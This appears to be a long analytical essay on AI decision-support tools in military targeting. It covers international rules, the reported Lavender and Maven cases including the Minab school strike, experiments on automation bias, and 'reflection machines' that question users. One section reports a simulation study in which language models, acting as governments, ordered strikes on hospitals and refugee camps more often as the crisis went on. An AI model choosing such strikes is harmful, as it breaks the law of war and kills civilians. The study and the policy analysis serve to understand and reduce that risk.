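Britain and NATO have policies that cover military AI in general. The British defence ministry's JSP 936 (2024) sets rules for AI across defence, including unarmed advisory tools. It is internal policy and binds the ministry's staff. NATO's 2021 AI strategy commits its members politically to principles that include lawfulness, accountability, traceability and the reduction of bias. Each member decides how to carry them out.

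The EU's AI Act of 2024 is more specific about advice. Article 14 requires providers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to interpret an output, disregard or override it, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to defer to machine advice despite available signs that it is wrong. The article mentions this bias particularly for systems that give people information or recommendations for decisions.

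That description closely fits the brigade's software, but Article 2 excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act therefore does not bind a brigade headquarters as it would a hospital or a bank. A defence ministry could still copy Article 14 into its purchasing contracts. The ministry would need to add a test, because an officer can know about automation bias and still accept a wrong recommendation.

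### International talks

The UN expert group on autonomous weapons largely leaves advisory tools aside, but the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have a wider scope. They took place in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña in 2026. About 60 states endorsed the Seoul "blueprint for action", which calls for appropriate human involvement in military AI. Only 35 of the 85 countries at A Coruña signed the closing document, and the United States and China did not.

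A separate declaration on military AI, which the United States launched in 2023, explicitly includes decision-support systems. Its signatories say they should train the people who use or approve such tools to understand the tools' limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly affirmed in resolution 79/239 that international law applies to AI in the military domain. All of these texts are statements of intent. International law is binding, but the resolution adds no duty to it.

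The newest and least formal understanding is between the US and China. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (Voice of America, 2026) reported that the agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. Even if written down, it would barely constrain the use of advisory tools, because an officer who clicks "approve" counts as involved.

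### Whether existing law is enough

In a Lieber Institute essay mainly about cyber operations, Pouw and Pijpers defend the existing rules. They argue that the drafters kept the law of war abstract so that it could govern new technology, and that this flexibility is a strength. Terms such as "excessive" and "feasible" were hard to apply long before AI. On this view, the brigade did not need a new treaty to know that it should have considered waiting. A detailed rule about today's software might be outdated within a few years. Pouw and Pijpers still accept that the speed and scale of AI can reduce or eliminate meaningful human involvement.

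Supporters of a new rule start from that concession. Amoroso and colleagues want a treaty requiring states to design, staff and train for human control, and the sponsors of the House bill want similar duties in national policy. The duty to verify a target applies to the officer on the night shift, who did not choose the ranking, cannot add an option to it and may have two minutes to do so. No binding international rule clearly requires anyone to test beforehand whether officers in that position notice a bad recommendation.

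The strongest case is therefore for new rules that govern the months before an attack. The law already forbids a strike on an unverified target, so a second prohibition would add little. Requiring militaries to test advisory tools with their users, record the options the tools show and repeat the test after a major update would make commanders more likely to meet their existing duties. National policy can impose these requirements sooner than a treaty can, but a government in a hurry can also remove them.

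## Finding where a tool narrows the commander's choice

The final screen rarely shows whether an officer had a real choice, because it doesn't show which options are missing. Finding out requires working back from the approval to the data and asking at each point what people in the headquarters could no longer see or choose. A staff can do this after an exercise, or an investigator after a strike.

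No commander can read every sensor feed, and a list of three options is more useful than a list of three hundred, so narrowing isn't a fault in itself. The trace is meant to find narrowing that the people in the headquarters didn't know about or couldn't undo.

### Tracing one decision backwards

The table applies seven points to the brigade's strike on the rocket launcher, in order from the approval back to the data. Some details are new and, like the rest of the case, invented.

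| Point | What to ask | The brigade's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | How long did each person have, and what else was waiting? | The officer had two minutes, with six more targets in the queue |
| Wording | How did the screen describe the target and the doubt about it? | "Rocket launcher, 85%", with no mention that the figure came from tests in open desert |
| Options left out | What could the force have done that the screen never offered? | Follow the launcher to an empty road |
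| Ranking | What put the first item first, and who chose that rule? | Time to strike, which programmers chose months earlier |
| Threshold | What score did an item need to appear, and what fell just short? | The cut-off was 80, so nobody saw a second vehicle that scored 79 |
| Labels | Who decided what counts as an example of a target? | A contractor sorted the training pictures and put some pipe trucks under "launcher" |
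| Collection | What did the sensors and databases fail to cover? | The thirty people who moved in after the last population update |

At each point, the person doing the trace notes who made the choice, whether the commander could see it, and whether anyone in the headquarters could have changed it in time. The next step is to replay the decision with only one setting changed and see what the commander would have received. In the brigade's case, reversing the ranking would have put the jet first, but waiting would still have been missing. Adding "keep watching" to the menu would have given the commander a better plan, so the problem was the menu, not the ranking.

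A replay needs the data, settings and software version from the day of the decision. Forces do not always keep records, even ones simpler than these. Tech Policy Press reports that the Pentagon, when pressed about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, said it could not determine whether AI had played a part.

A trace of where a tool narrows the commander's choice has to cover the staff's habits as well as the software. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Opinio Juris, 2026) attributes the problem both to a tool's error rate and to workflows that depend on outdated or incomplete data.

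Few menus include the question of whether to strike at all. Summers (2026) explains in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* that, in British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser considers whether to carry it out. A lawful strike can still split a coalition or lose a force the help of local people. A list of lawful targets doesn't raise the policy question, so someone has to remember to ask it.

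### Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy

The trace can be applied to a real campaign, the war in Gaza that began in October 2023, using press reports on three Israeli systems. The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings to attack. Lavender marks people as suspected militants. Where's Daddy? monitors the people Lavender has marked and alerts the military when they return home, often to their families, according to reporting that The Conversation summarises. Most public detail about Lavender comes from *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call. Abraham interviewed six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with these tools.

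They made the claim, described earlier, that reviewing each target took about 20 seconds. They also said that in the first weeks of the war the army approved the use of Lavender's lists without requiring officers to check why the machine had picked someone or to examine the raw intelligence. That left officers with the kind of finished, context-free profile that Villar criticises.

Where's Daddy? narrowed the choice of when and where to strike. It alerted officers when a man came home, which is when his family was most likely to be with him. Officers could in principle have waited until he left, but the system did not alert them when he did. The sources said that the army preferred to strike people at home because they were easier to find there.

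The threshold for listing someone narrows the choice at an earlier stage. By Abraham's account, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of being a militant. Commanders set the score that put a person on the list, which at its peak held as many as 37,000 names. One source said that when the army used a broader definition of a Hamas operative, the system began to flag police officers and civil defence workers. Another objected that the training data had included civil defence workers, which is a labelling problem. An officer with one name on the screen could not see these choices. The data reportedly included signs such as membership of a WhatsApp group with a known militant or frequent changes of phone, which may point to the wrong person because phones pass from one person to another.

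The sources put Lavender's error rate at roughly 10%, a figure that reportedly came from a manual check of several hundred names. If that rate held for all 37,000 names, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake, though being on it did not mean that a strike followed. The check measured only whether each marked person belonged to Hamas under the definition then in use, so a looser definition would have made the same list look more accurate. It did not count relatives and neighbours in the house.

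The Israeli military rejects much of this account. It told +972 that it does not use AI to incriminate people, that its systems are auxiliary tools for officers, and that an analyst must independently verify that each target is lawful. It told the *Guardian* that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people approved for attack.

Some of the story comes from on-the-record sources. The military publicly described the Gospel in November 2023 as a way to produce targets quickly, and its reply confirms that Lavender exists in some form. The best-known figure, a rise from 50 targets a year in Gaza to 100 a day, came from Aviv Kochavi, who headed the Israeli military until January 2023. He was describing the 11-day war of 2021, so 100 a day was a wartime rate rather than a yearly average.

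The 20 seconds, the 37,000 names, the 10% and the moving threshold remain allegations. They are somewhat credible because they are specific and come from several people with first-hand knowledge, but no independent inspection of the system is public. The military's reply does not rule out the short reviews, since a required independent check could still last only 20 seconds. But the two sides contradict each other on whether a name from Lavender was treated as a decision or as a lead. Time stamps from the approval screens and a log of threshold changes would do much to settle that dispute.

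### The 2026 campaign against Iran

The United States used Maven on a larger scale in Operation Epic Fury, its air and missile campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credited Maven and a companion data platform with enabling strikes on more than 13,000 targets. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count that gives the same total for the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. According to Just Security, the military reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets on the first day, ten times as many as it could process before Maven.

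Klare describes how users could ask the software to list one kind of target, such as radar stations or senior commanders, in order of strategic importance. A commander could then choose a target and a strike package on the same screen. After an attack, the software could read the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. Like the brigade's ranking by time to strike, this ranking does not account for civilian harm, which is checked separately.

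Stanley told Congress that the tools had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds", but he did not say which stage takes seconds. If it is searching data, officers may have more time to think, but if it is approving a strike, they have almost none. He also said in the statement that synchronising targeting in the region had gone from weeks to hours, so "seconds" probably does not describe the whole process. Working out the review time per target from the daily total would also require knowing how many people were reviewing.

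Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, promised that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". The trace starts from that final decision and examines what information and options the humans had when they made it.

### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the campaign, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN mission put the death toll at 157 and found grounds to believe that the US strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts range from 150 to about 180 dead, most of them children. A preliminary US assessment found the United States at fault, an official told NPR (Michigan Public, 2026). In May, Cooper said the full investigation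 was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026), but the Pentagon had still not published its findings in late October. This account therefore relies on press reports, many of which cite unnamed officials.

In this case the trace works better if it starts from the data, because most of the reporting covers that part. The site had once belonged to a military compound. Satellite images show that it gained separate entrances by early 2016 and an outdoor play area by 2017, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In 2019 a US intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them, but in a system that did not connect to the main military intelligence database, where the site kept its old label.

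Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes. How Maven scored or ranked it is not public. A summary of US press reports in the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网, *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), adds that some staff at US Central Command had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir responded that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence. If both accounts are right, neither those staff nor Palantir considered this check their own job.

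*US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) reports a different failure. Three of CNN's sources said that the Pentagon's target-development platform did carry repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". The two failures need different remedies. If staff were waiting for a flag that the software was never going to raise, they needed to know what it did not check. If people bypassed a flag that was there, another one would have been little use, and the problem to examine is the pace and who set it. Both accounts could be true, since the people who built the target files may not have been the people who approved them.

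Because a building does not move, the command could have struck other sites first and asked for a new look at this one, an option it does not always have with a mobile launcher. A delay might have lost the surprise of the first day, but someone could have weighed that risk against the age of the file.

The part AI played is disputed. According to Klare, officials told the *New York Times* in March that the cause was probably "human error in wartime" and not new technology. heise's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* also finds that, contrary to early reports, a chatbot such as Claude apparently did not play a decisive role in choosing the target. In September Bloomberg, citing officials involved in the unreleased review, listed overreliance on AI as a contributing cause, along with flawed intelligence, old imagery and staffing cuts. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That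 Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) repeats that list, but its headline presents AI as the only cause. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. People failed to update a database, software may have carried the outdated entry into a list of recommended targets, and a person may have approved it. Even if Petraeus is right about the last step, that person may have had no sign that a school was there.

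The strike was part of the background to a hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that witnesses told members of Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. The hearing appears to be the one listed in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. Its five witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. The commission also took the *‘Lavender’* article into its record, which makes the article part of the debate in Congress but does not verify its claims.

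### What language models choose in a simulated war

The Minab case concerns a stale entry that a tool may have passed on. A language model that drafts courses of action adds a risk because it determines which options are written down. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) tested what three models choose when they can order strikes themselves.

In each simulation, one model played all six countries in a crisis that lasted 14 turns. On every turn, each country took up to three actions from a fixed list of 30, ranging from diplomatic messages to air strikes. A second prompt summarised the results and started the next turn. Drinkall ran 90 simulations, ten for each of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 in each of three regional settings.

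Half of the menu consisted of strikes: five on military targets, five on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps, and five on "dual-use" targets such as ports and power stations, which the law sometimes allows a force to attack. Drinkall gave each civilian or dual-use strike an expected death toll, averaged from three real attacks of that kind. A strike on a bridge counted as 5 deaths and one on a residential city as 221.

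| | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 | LLaMA 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with at least one strike on a civilian target | about a third | 17% | 67% |
| Civilian-target strikes per simulation | 1.50 | 0.90 | 3.47 |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 16.8 | 14.8 | 17.4 |
| Expected deaths per civilian or dual-use strike, turns 1–4 | 13.4 | 12.5 | 24.9 |
| Expected deaths per civilian or dual-use strike, turns 10–14 | 22.0 | 23.3 | 37.4 |

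All three models sometimes chose targets that the law forbids, and all three chose more harmful targets as the crisis went on. The last two rows are averages per strike, so the increase reflects worse targets and not just more strikes. LLaMA 3.1 was clearly more likely than the other two to hit a civilian target at least once, but its number of such strikes differed statistically only from Gemini 2.5's. The models did not differ reliably on dual-use targets, and the region made little difference to how often they struck civilian targets.

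Six countries each taking up to three actions per turn over 14 turns makes up to 252 actions per simulation, so even LLaMA 3.1 directed only about 1.4% of them at civilian targets. A planner could therefore see dozens of sensible suggestions before an unlawful one, and may have stopped reading closely by then.

The models made these choices as simulated governments, rather than advising an officer who could refuse. Drinkall acknowledges that the menu, about half of which was strikes, may have encouraged aggression, that the death tolls are rough, and that no human players took the same test. The results therefore cannot show that the models are worse than officers. They also do not cover Claude, which was in Maven during the Iran campaign, or later models such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, so the rates may not apply to them.

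The comparison between models is more useful than the rates. Given the same crisis and the same menu of options, different models recommended different strikes, so Drinkall argues that choosing a model means choosing how much legal and moral risk to accept. The Pentagon is now replacing Claude with other companies' models, so a planner who types the same question after the change may get different options. The only way to measure the difference is to replay old cases on both models.

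### The case for the tools

Staff working without AI also miss errors. In 1999 US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after the CIA marked a Yugoslav arms agency in the wrong place on the map and databases still listed the embassy at an old address. The case closely resembles Minab. A tool that compared every target with recent imagery and every agency's notes might have prevented both strikes. Summers argues that allies should also use the technology that speeds up targeting to strengthen oversight.

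There is good evidence that these tools help a staff consider more information. Maven brings many sources onto one screen, and the target numbers in Iran would be hard to explain otherwise. The evidence that the tools reduce mistakes is much weaker. Stanley's statement says that advanced AI can sift large datasets faster "and often more accurately" than an analyst alone, but gives no figures. In older Pentagon data, however, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts, and fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather, according to Air Force Times. Those figures were public by 2024 and are weak evidence about the current software. They also compare the machine with the analyst, when the useful comparison is between analysts with the tool and analysts without it, given the same cases and the same amount of time.

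Greater accuracy may not mean fewer wrong strikes. Suppose, with invented figures, that a staff approves 100 targets a day and gets 4% of them wrong, or four a day. If a tool halves the error rate but the staff now approves 1,000 targets a day, it gets 20 wrong. Whether civilians are safer depends on what the force does with the time it saves.

Since Minab, Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. The added verification could help if it checks sources that the first tool did not. Software that checks a target against the main database would have found no problem with the Minab entry, because the analyst's 2019 note was not stored there.

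## How often people follow wrong machine advice

Human approval is a safeguard only if people reject bad recommendations, and how often they do varies widely between experiments. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) estimates that cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point followed about one wrong recommendation in twelve. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), the physicians let a false label guide their treatment of 60 imaginary patients, and most still believed it afterwards.

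Accepting wrong advice is an error of commission, and failing to act because the system gave no alert is an error of omission. Most of the experiments measure only errors of commission, so they provide little evidence about cases like the brigade's, where the software never listed waiting as an option.

### Why people defer

People tend to adjust too little from the first answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring. An analyst who reads "rocket launcher, 85%" before opening the video will probably look for a launcher. If the analyst writes down a judgment first, that judgment can become the anchor instead. The order matters when comparing experiments, because some show the advice first and others ask for a judgment first.

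People also treat the options on the screen as the only ones. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026) imagines aircraft with minutes of fuel left and an AI that highlights a single building, reducing the decision to "one bright box". This can happen even to people who don't trust the software much. The brigade's operations officer disliked the software's first suggestion but still chose from its list.

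Authority also makes soldiers more likely to follow a machine's advice, because they learn to work within a chain of command and their superiors have approved the tool. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, notes that people sometimes trust AI because they have watched others use it, and that leaders set the norms for adopting it. Kahn and colleagues add that organisations may tell staff, through standing procedures, to trust a tool more than its accuracy warrants. In that case the fault lies more with the organisation than with the operator's psychology.

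Fear of blame can also lead officers to follow the tool. An officer who approves a recommended strike that goes wrong can point to the tool and everyone who endorsed it, but one who wrongly overrides the tool may have to answer alone. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, describe a related effect called moral buffering, in which people defer to a machine partly to protect themselves from guilt. But fear of blame may instead lead officers to refuse a strike, because people generally judge harmful inaction less harshly than harmful action, and refusing is usually inaction. Which pressure is stronger probably depends on what the commander punishes.

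Psychologists often summarise such effects by distinguishing fast, habitual thinking from slow, analytical thinking. Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2025) use this distinction in *A Taxonomy of Questions for Critical Reflection in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making* to explain how an interruption might help, by breaking the habit of accepting an answer. The distinction is a simplification, because people can also use slow, analytical thinking to justify the machine's answer.

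### Two kinds of disaster

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 in separate incidents, killing three aircrew. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the incidents to a cascade of human and machine failures. An automated aid made an error, and the crews deferred to it partly because established practice favoured the automatic settings.

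Algorithm aversion is the opposite failure, in which people reject advice that is better than their own judgment. In 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified an airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. A headquarters that trained its staff only to distrust software would risk more such errors.

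### Experiments with soldiers and cadets

Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest of these experiments, with 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly planes from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they classified ten planes, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, they then saw advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

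Participants changed their answer after 23% of the recommendations. For AI advice, the estimated chance of switching was 20% among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% among those with a moderate amount and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. But switching was often right, and participants had identified only about 53% of the practice planes correctly, barely better than chance, so many had little reason to prefer their own answer.

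Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets in 2025 and compared them with 702 of the earlier participants, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. They looked at the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice by eye. When the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%, after adjustment for differences such as age, practice scores and knowledge of AI. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still being tested. The description made little difference to how often civilians switched.

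The cadets were no better at accepting good advice. Both groups reportedly rejected correct advice in about 45% of all the trials counted, but that figure is doubtful. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant. But the 236 cadets had five easy rounds each, with AI advice in about 44% of them. That makes roughly 519 trials with advice, and 516 were counted. Unless the AI disagreed with the cadets almost every time, the count must include trials in which it agreed with them. A cadet who kept a correct answer after the AI agreed would then count as rejecting good advice. The rates for following wrong advice would also be too low, because participants who had already chosen the AI's wrong answer could not switch to it.

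Dobos and colleagues found that machine advice, whether right or wrong, made no statistically significant difference. They put 81 Australian trainee officers in charge of a simulated remote-controlled gun. Each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, in which a stranger approached or passed friendly troops, and decided whether to shoot. Some clips carried correct or incorrect labels like those of image-recognition software. In one set of clips, the trainees made more mistakes when the stranger held a camera than when he held a rifle, so there was room for accurate labels to help, but they didn't measurably do so.

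The researchers had warned the trainees that labels could be wrong, and a sample of 81 could easily miss a modest effect. The full report, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, limits the conclusion to simple situations in which people feel confident in what they see. Officers choosing from a ranked list are often in a different situation because they have no direct view of the target.

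*Black Box Warfare* (2026) comes closest to imitating a real targeting tool, with two experiments using a replica of a military decision-support system. Its abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion among 2,015 Israeli military personnel. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, explains that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software. The gap was widest when a strike would cause heavy civilian harm, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

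Shereshevsky concludes that legal scholars have assumed automation bias without testing for it, but cautions that this is a single study. The criticism is fair, but the study compares advice from a machine with advice from an officer. A group could approve fewer strikes when a machine recommends them than when an officer does, and still approve many that it should refuse. A survey also could not reproduce the reported pressure behind the 20-second reviews in Gaza.

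The participants most like senior commanders were officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, whom Lushenko surveyed in October 2023. The Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* reports that each officer rated their trust in nine AI systems whose features were varied at random. The officers were sceptical of working with machines in a war against a near-peer adversary. They trusted AI more if it served non-lethal purposes, left people some control and came under international oversight. Lushenko argues that this contradicts claims that soldiers defer uncritically to machines, but the survey measured the officers' stated trust and did not test whether they caught wrong recommendations.

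### Physicians with a false label

Vinas and colleagues tested whether professionals would learn from experience that a system was wrong. They recruited practising doctors online, who averaged 13 years' experience in the first experiment and 11 in the second. Each doctor saw 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half less sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. The doctor decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

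| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Real effect of the drug | Helped both groups equally | Helped nobody |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Average rating of the drug for "highly sensitive" patients, out of 100 | 70 | 68 |
| Average rating for "less sensitive" patients | 51 | 47 |
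| Correct rating for both | 50 | 0 |

The physicians' choices made the labels look accurate. In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients recovered, against 20% of untreated ones. Because the physicians treated more of the "highly sensitive" patients, about 65% of that group would have recovered, against 48% of the others. A military force could be misled in the same way if it sends its drones only to places a tool recommends. It will make most of its finds there, which will make the tool seem accurate.

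Physicians with a favorable view of AI did not follow the labels measurably more than other physicians, so surveys of trust may not predict how often people follow a machine's advice. The experiments do not show that physicians followed the labels because they came from a machine, since no group received the same labels from a human. An earlier study by the same team found the same pattern in lay people, even though it did not describe the classification as AI-based. The physicians also lacked the medical history and test results that they could have checked the label against in a clinic.

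This result is compatible with the cadets' because the tasks differed. The cadets gave their own answer first and could check the advice against a picture. The physicians saw the label first and could refute it only by keeping a tally over many cases. Judging a single strike recommendation may resemble the cadets' task if there is clear video. Judging whether a tool is reliable over a month of strikes is closer to the physicians' task but harder, because the staff don't find out straight away who was in the building.

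### The average over 106 experiments

In 2024 Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments on people working with AI. Lushenko summarises it as finding that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Fischer and colleagues describe the same study as showing that accuracy generally falls when people use decision-support systems, which is a stronger claim. If a person is right 70% of the time, a machine 90% and the two together 85%, the pair does worse than the machine alone, but using the machine has still made the person much more accurate.

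The average is still evidence against expecting a human reviewer to reliably catch a machine's errors and accept its good advice. But it combines many kinds of task, so it cannot serve as an error rate for a military headquarters.

### Why explanations often fail

According to Fischer and colleagues, the meta-analysis found that explanations from the software did not significantly improve the joint performance of people and software, and other studies found that explanations can make people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it is correct. Numbers can make an output look more objective than it is, even to experts. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that oversimplified or mentally demanding explanations can encourage misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

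Suppose the brigade's software wrongly labels a truck carrying pipes as a rocket launcher and highlights the long tubes on its back to explain the label. The explanation is accurate, because the tubes did produce the label, and persuasive, because launchers have tubes too. But it gives the officer no new evidence about what the tubes are, whereas a second image from another angle might.

Explanations also tend to be narrow. Fischer and colleagues quote a participant in an earlier study of clinical tools who said that doctors dislike explanations that amount to "this is how I do it, take it or leave it". A user may care more about what the data leave out or which alternatives the system overlooked.

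The Israeli result seems to suggest the opposite, since more information removed the preference for human advice. But greater acceptance of machine advice is an improvement only when the advice is good. To test whether an explanation helps, an experiment has to include wrong recommendations and count how often people reject them.

### Expertise, stakes and workload

Expertise seems to help when it gives people an independent way to check the machine's advice. During practice, the cadets recognised planes correctly 77% of the time, compared with 52% for the civilians, although practice scores did not predict who followed wrong advice. The physicians' medical experience gave them no way to check the labels, because the disease was fictitious.

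Higher stakes make people try harder, but the extra effort doesn't necessarily help them reject wrong advice. In *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026), 52 online participants diagnosed an invented disease in cartoon creatures made of blocks, first alone and then with an AI that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases. The disease was mild for one group, with a £1.50 bonus at risk, and life-threatening for the other, with £4.50 at risk. The high-stakes group spent longer on the AI's advice than the low-stakes group but made more wrong diagnoses when the AI was wrong. People who took longer were more likely to keep a correct first diagnosis in the low-stakes group, but not in the high-stakes group.

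Johnson suggests that people under pressure who can't confirm their own judgment may let the machine decide. The evidence is weak, because both groups rated the task as equally important, so the larger bonus may not have made the stakes feel higher. In the Israeli experiments, the prospect of heavy civilian harm made participants warier of the software. The results may differ because soldiers considering civilian deaths respond differently from internet users with three pounds at stake.

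There is less evidence on workload. In the nine-country experiment, people switched about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds allowed less time or hid more of the plane, so taking advice was often sensible. Participants also had only one task, whereas a night-shift officer may have a queue of targets and a superior on the phone.

A tool's accuracy also affects how closely people check it. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more errors of deference when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A brigade whose tool has been right for months may therefore be less likely to notice when it makes a mistake.

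## How a reflection machine works and how to build one

A reflection machine asks an officer a specific question about the decision she is about to make. The question is meant to give her a reason to check a tool that is usually right. Most of the design work is finding that question, because she can click past a generic one like "Are you sure?" as easily as she accepts the recommendation.

### From falsification to reflection

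The idea began in student theses at Radboud University in the Netherlands, under the name "falsification machine". *Falsification machines in medical decision making* (van Eerdt, 2021) describes a system that asks questions or points out important factors, during or after a decision, to check that the user decided consciously and considered the relevant facts. The thesis cites a 1999 study of doctors who consulted diagnostic software. They corrected a wrong diagnosis in 12% of cases but abandoned a correct one in 6%, and a well-placed question might prevent some of those errors.

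Older programs called critiquing systems checked a user's solution and pointed out faults. *Falsification Machines* (2021), a thesis from the same month, adapted them to increase the user's sense of responsibility rather than their performance. The two aims can conflict. Suppose a question makes a doctor spend five minutes re-examining a correct diagnosis, which she then keeps. The question took up her time without making the diagnosis more accurate, but it served the aim of responsibility because she can now explain why she is right.

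More theses followed. *The Effects of Falsification Machines on the Quality of Clinical Decision-Making* (2021) described a machine that thinks "against" the user. Players in *Falsification machines*, a blackjack study, received two questions after their first answer. By early 2022 students were using the name "reflection machine", and *Reflection Machines in a Preventive Frisking Context* (2022) compared three versions for police searches for weapons in cities such as Amsterdam. The frisking thesis comes closest of all these studies to the use of armed force.

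Haselager, Schraffenberger and colleagues set out the fullest version of the proposal in *Reflection Machines* (2023). They credit Cornelissen and colleagues with the first technical prototype, published in 2022. They describe a decision-support system as thinking "for" the human and a reflection machine as thinking "against" them, whether the decision is good or bad. The user may then switch to another option or keep the first one with better reasons.

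### How the 2022 prototype finds a question

The first prototype works on four multiple-choice cases. Two are medical, about a patient losing weight and a patient with a cough. Two are simplified versions of real Dutch court cases, a shooting in which the defendant pleaded self-defence and a death caused by a tile thrown from a viaduct. The user reads the case, sees a machine recommendation and picks one of four answers. The prototype then asks a single question, and the user can keep or change the answer. None of the cases has an official right answer, and the developers chose the recommendations arbitrarily.

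The program relies on a table with a row for each possible answer and a column for each feature, such as fever. A positive number means that the feature goes with the answer, a negative number means that it does not, and zero means that the relationship is unknown. The program compares the numbers for the user's answer (*a*) with a second set of numbers (*b*) and calculates its confidence in the user:

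confidence = 1 − (1/*n*) × Σ |*aᵢ* − *bᵢ*| / 2

Here *n* is the number of features with a known value for the user's answer. Dividing by 2 keeps the result between 0 and 1.

For example, a doctor might decide that a child with stomach ache has flu. With invented numbers, the table gives flu 0.8 for fever and 0.6 for tiredness, while the case notes record tiredness (0.6) but no fever (−0.8). The gap is 1.6 for fever and zero for tiredness, an average of 0.8, so confidence is 1 − ½ × 0.8, or 60%. Fever accounts for the whole shortfall, so it is the leading candidate for a question of the form "Did you consider the following?"

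The second set of numbers can come from three sources, and the developers wrote a separate module for each. One module compares the user's answer with the machine's recommendation, and another compares it with the case notes. A third was meant to compare it with the program's own diagnosis, but in the prototype it also received the machine's recommendation. The program adjusts each score for the size of the gap on that feature and asks about the feature with the lowest score. If no score is below 25%, the chance of guessing correctly among four answers, it asks "Are you sure?" instead.

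Comparing the user with the recommendation fails when the user has accepted the recommendation, which is the situation that worries people about decision support. The two sets of numbers are then identical, confidence is 100%, and the module produces no question. The comparison with the case notes still works. Over 50 runs, about nine tenths of its scores fell below the 25% line, compared with a fifth for the other two modules. This was partly because each case description contained evidence for all four answers and so conflicted with any answer the user chose. The developers also filled in the strengths in the table at random. Their test shows that a program can produce varied questions from very little data, but not that the questions are good.

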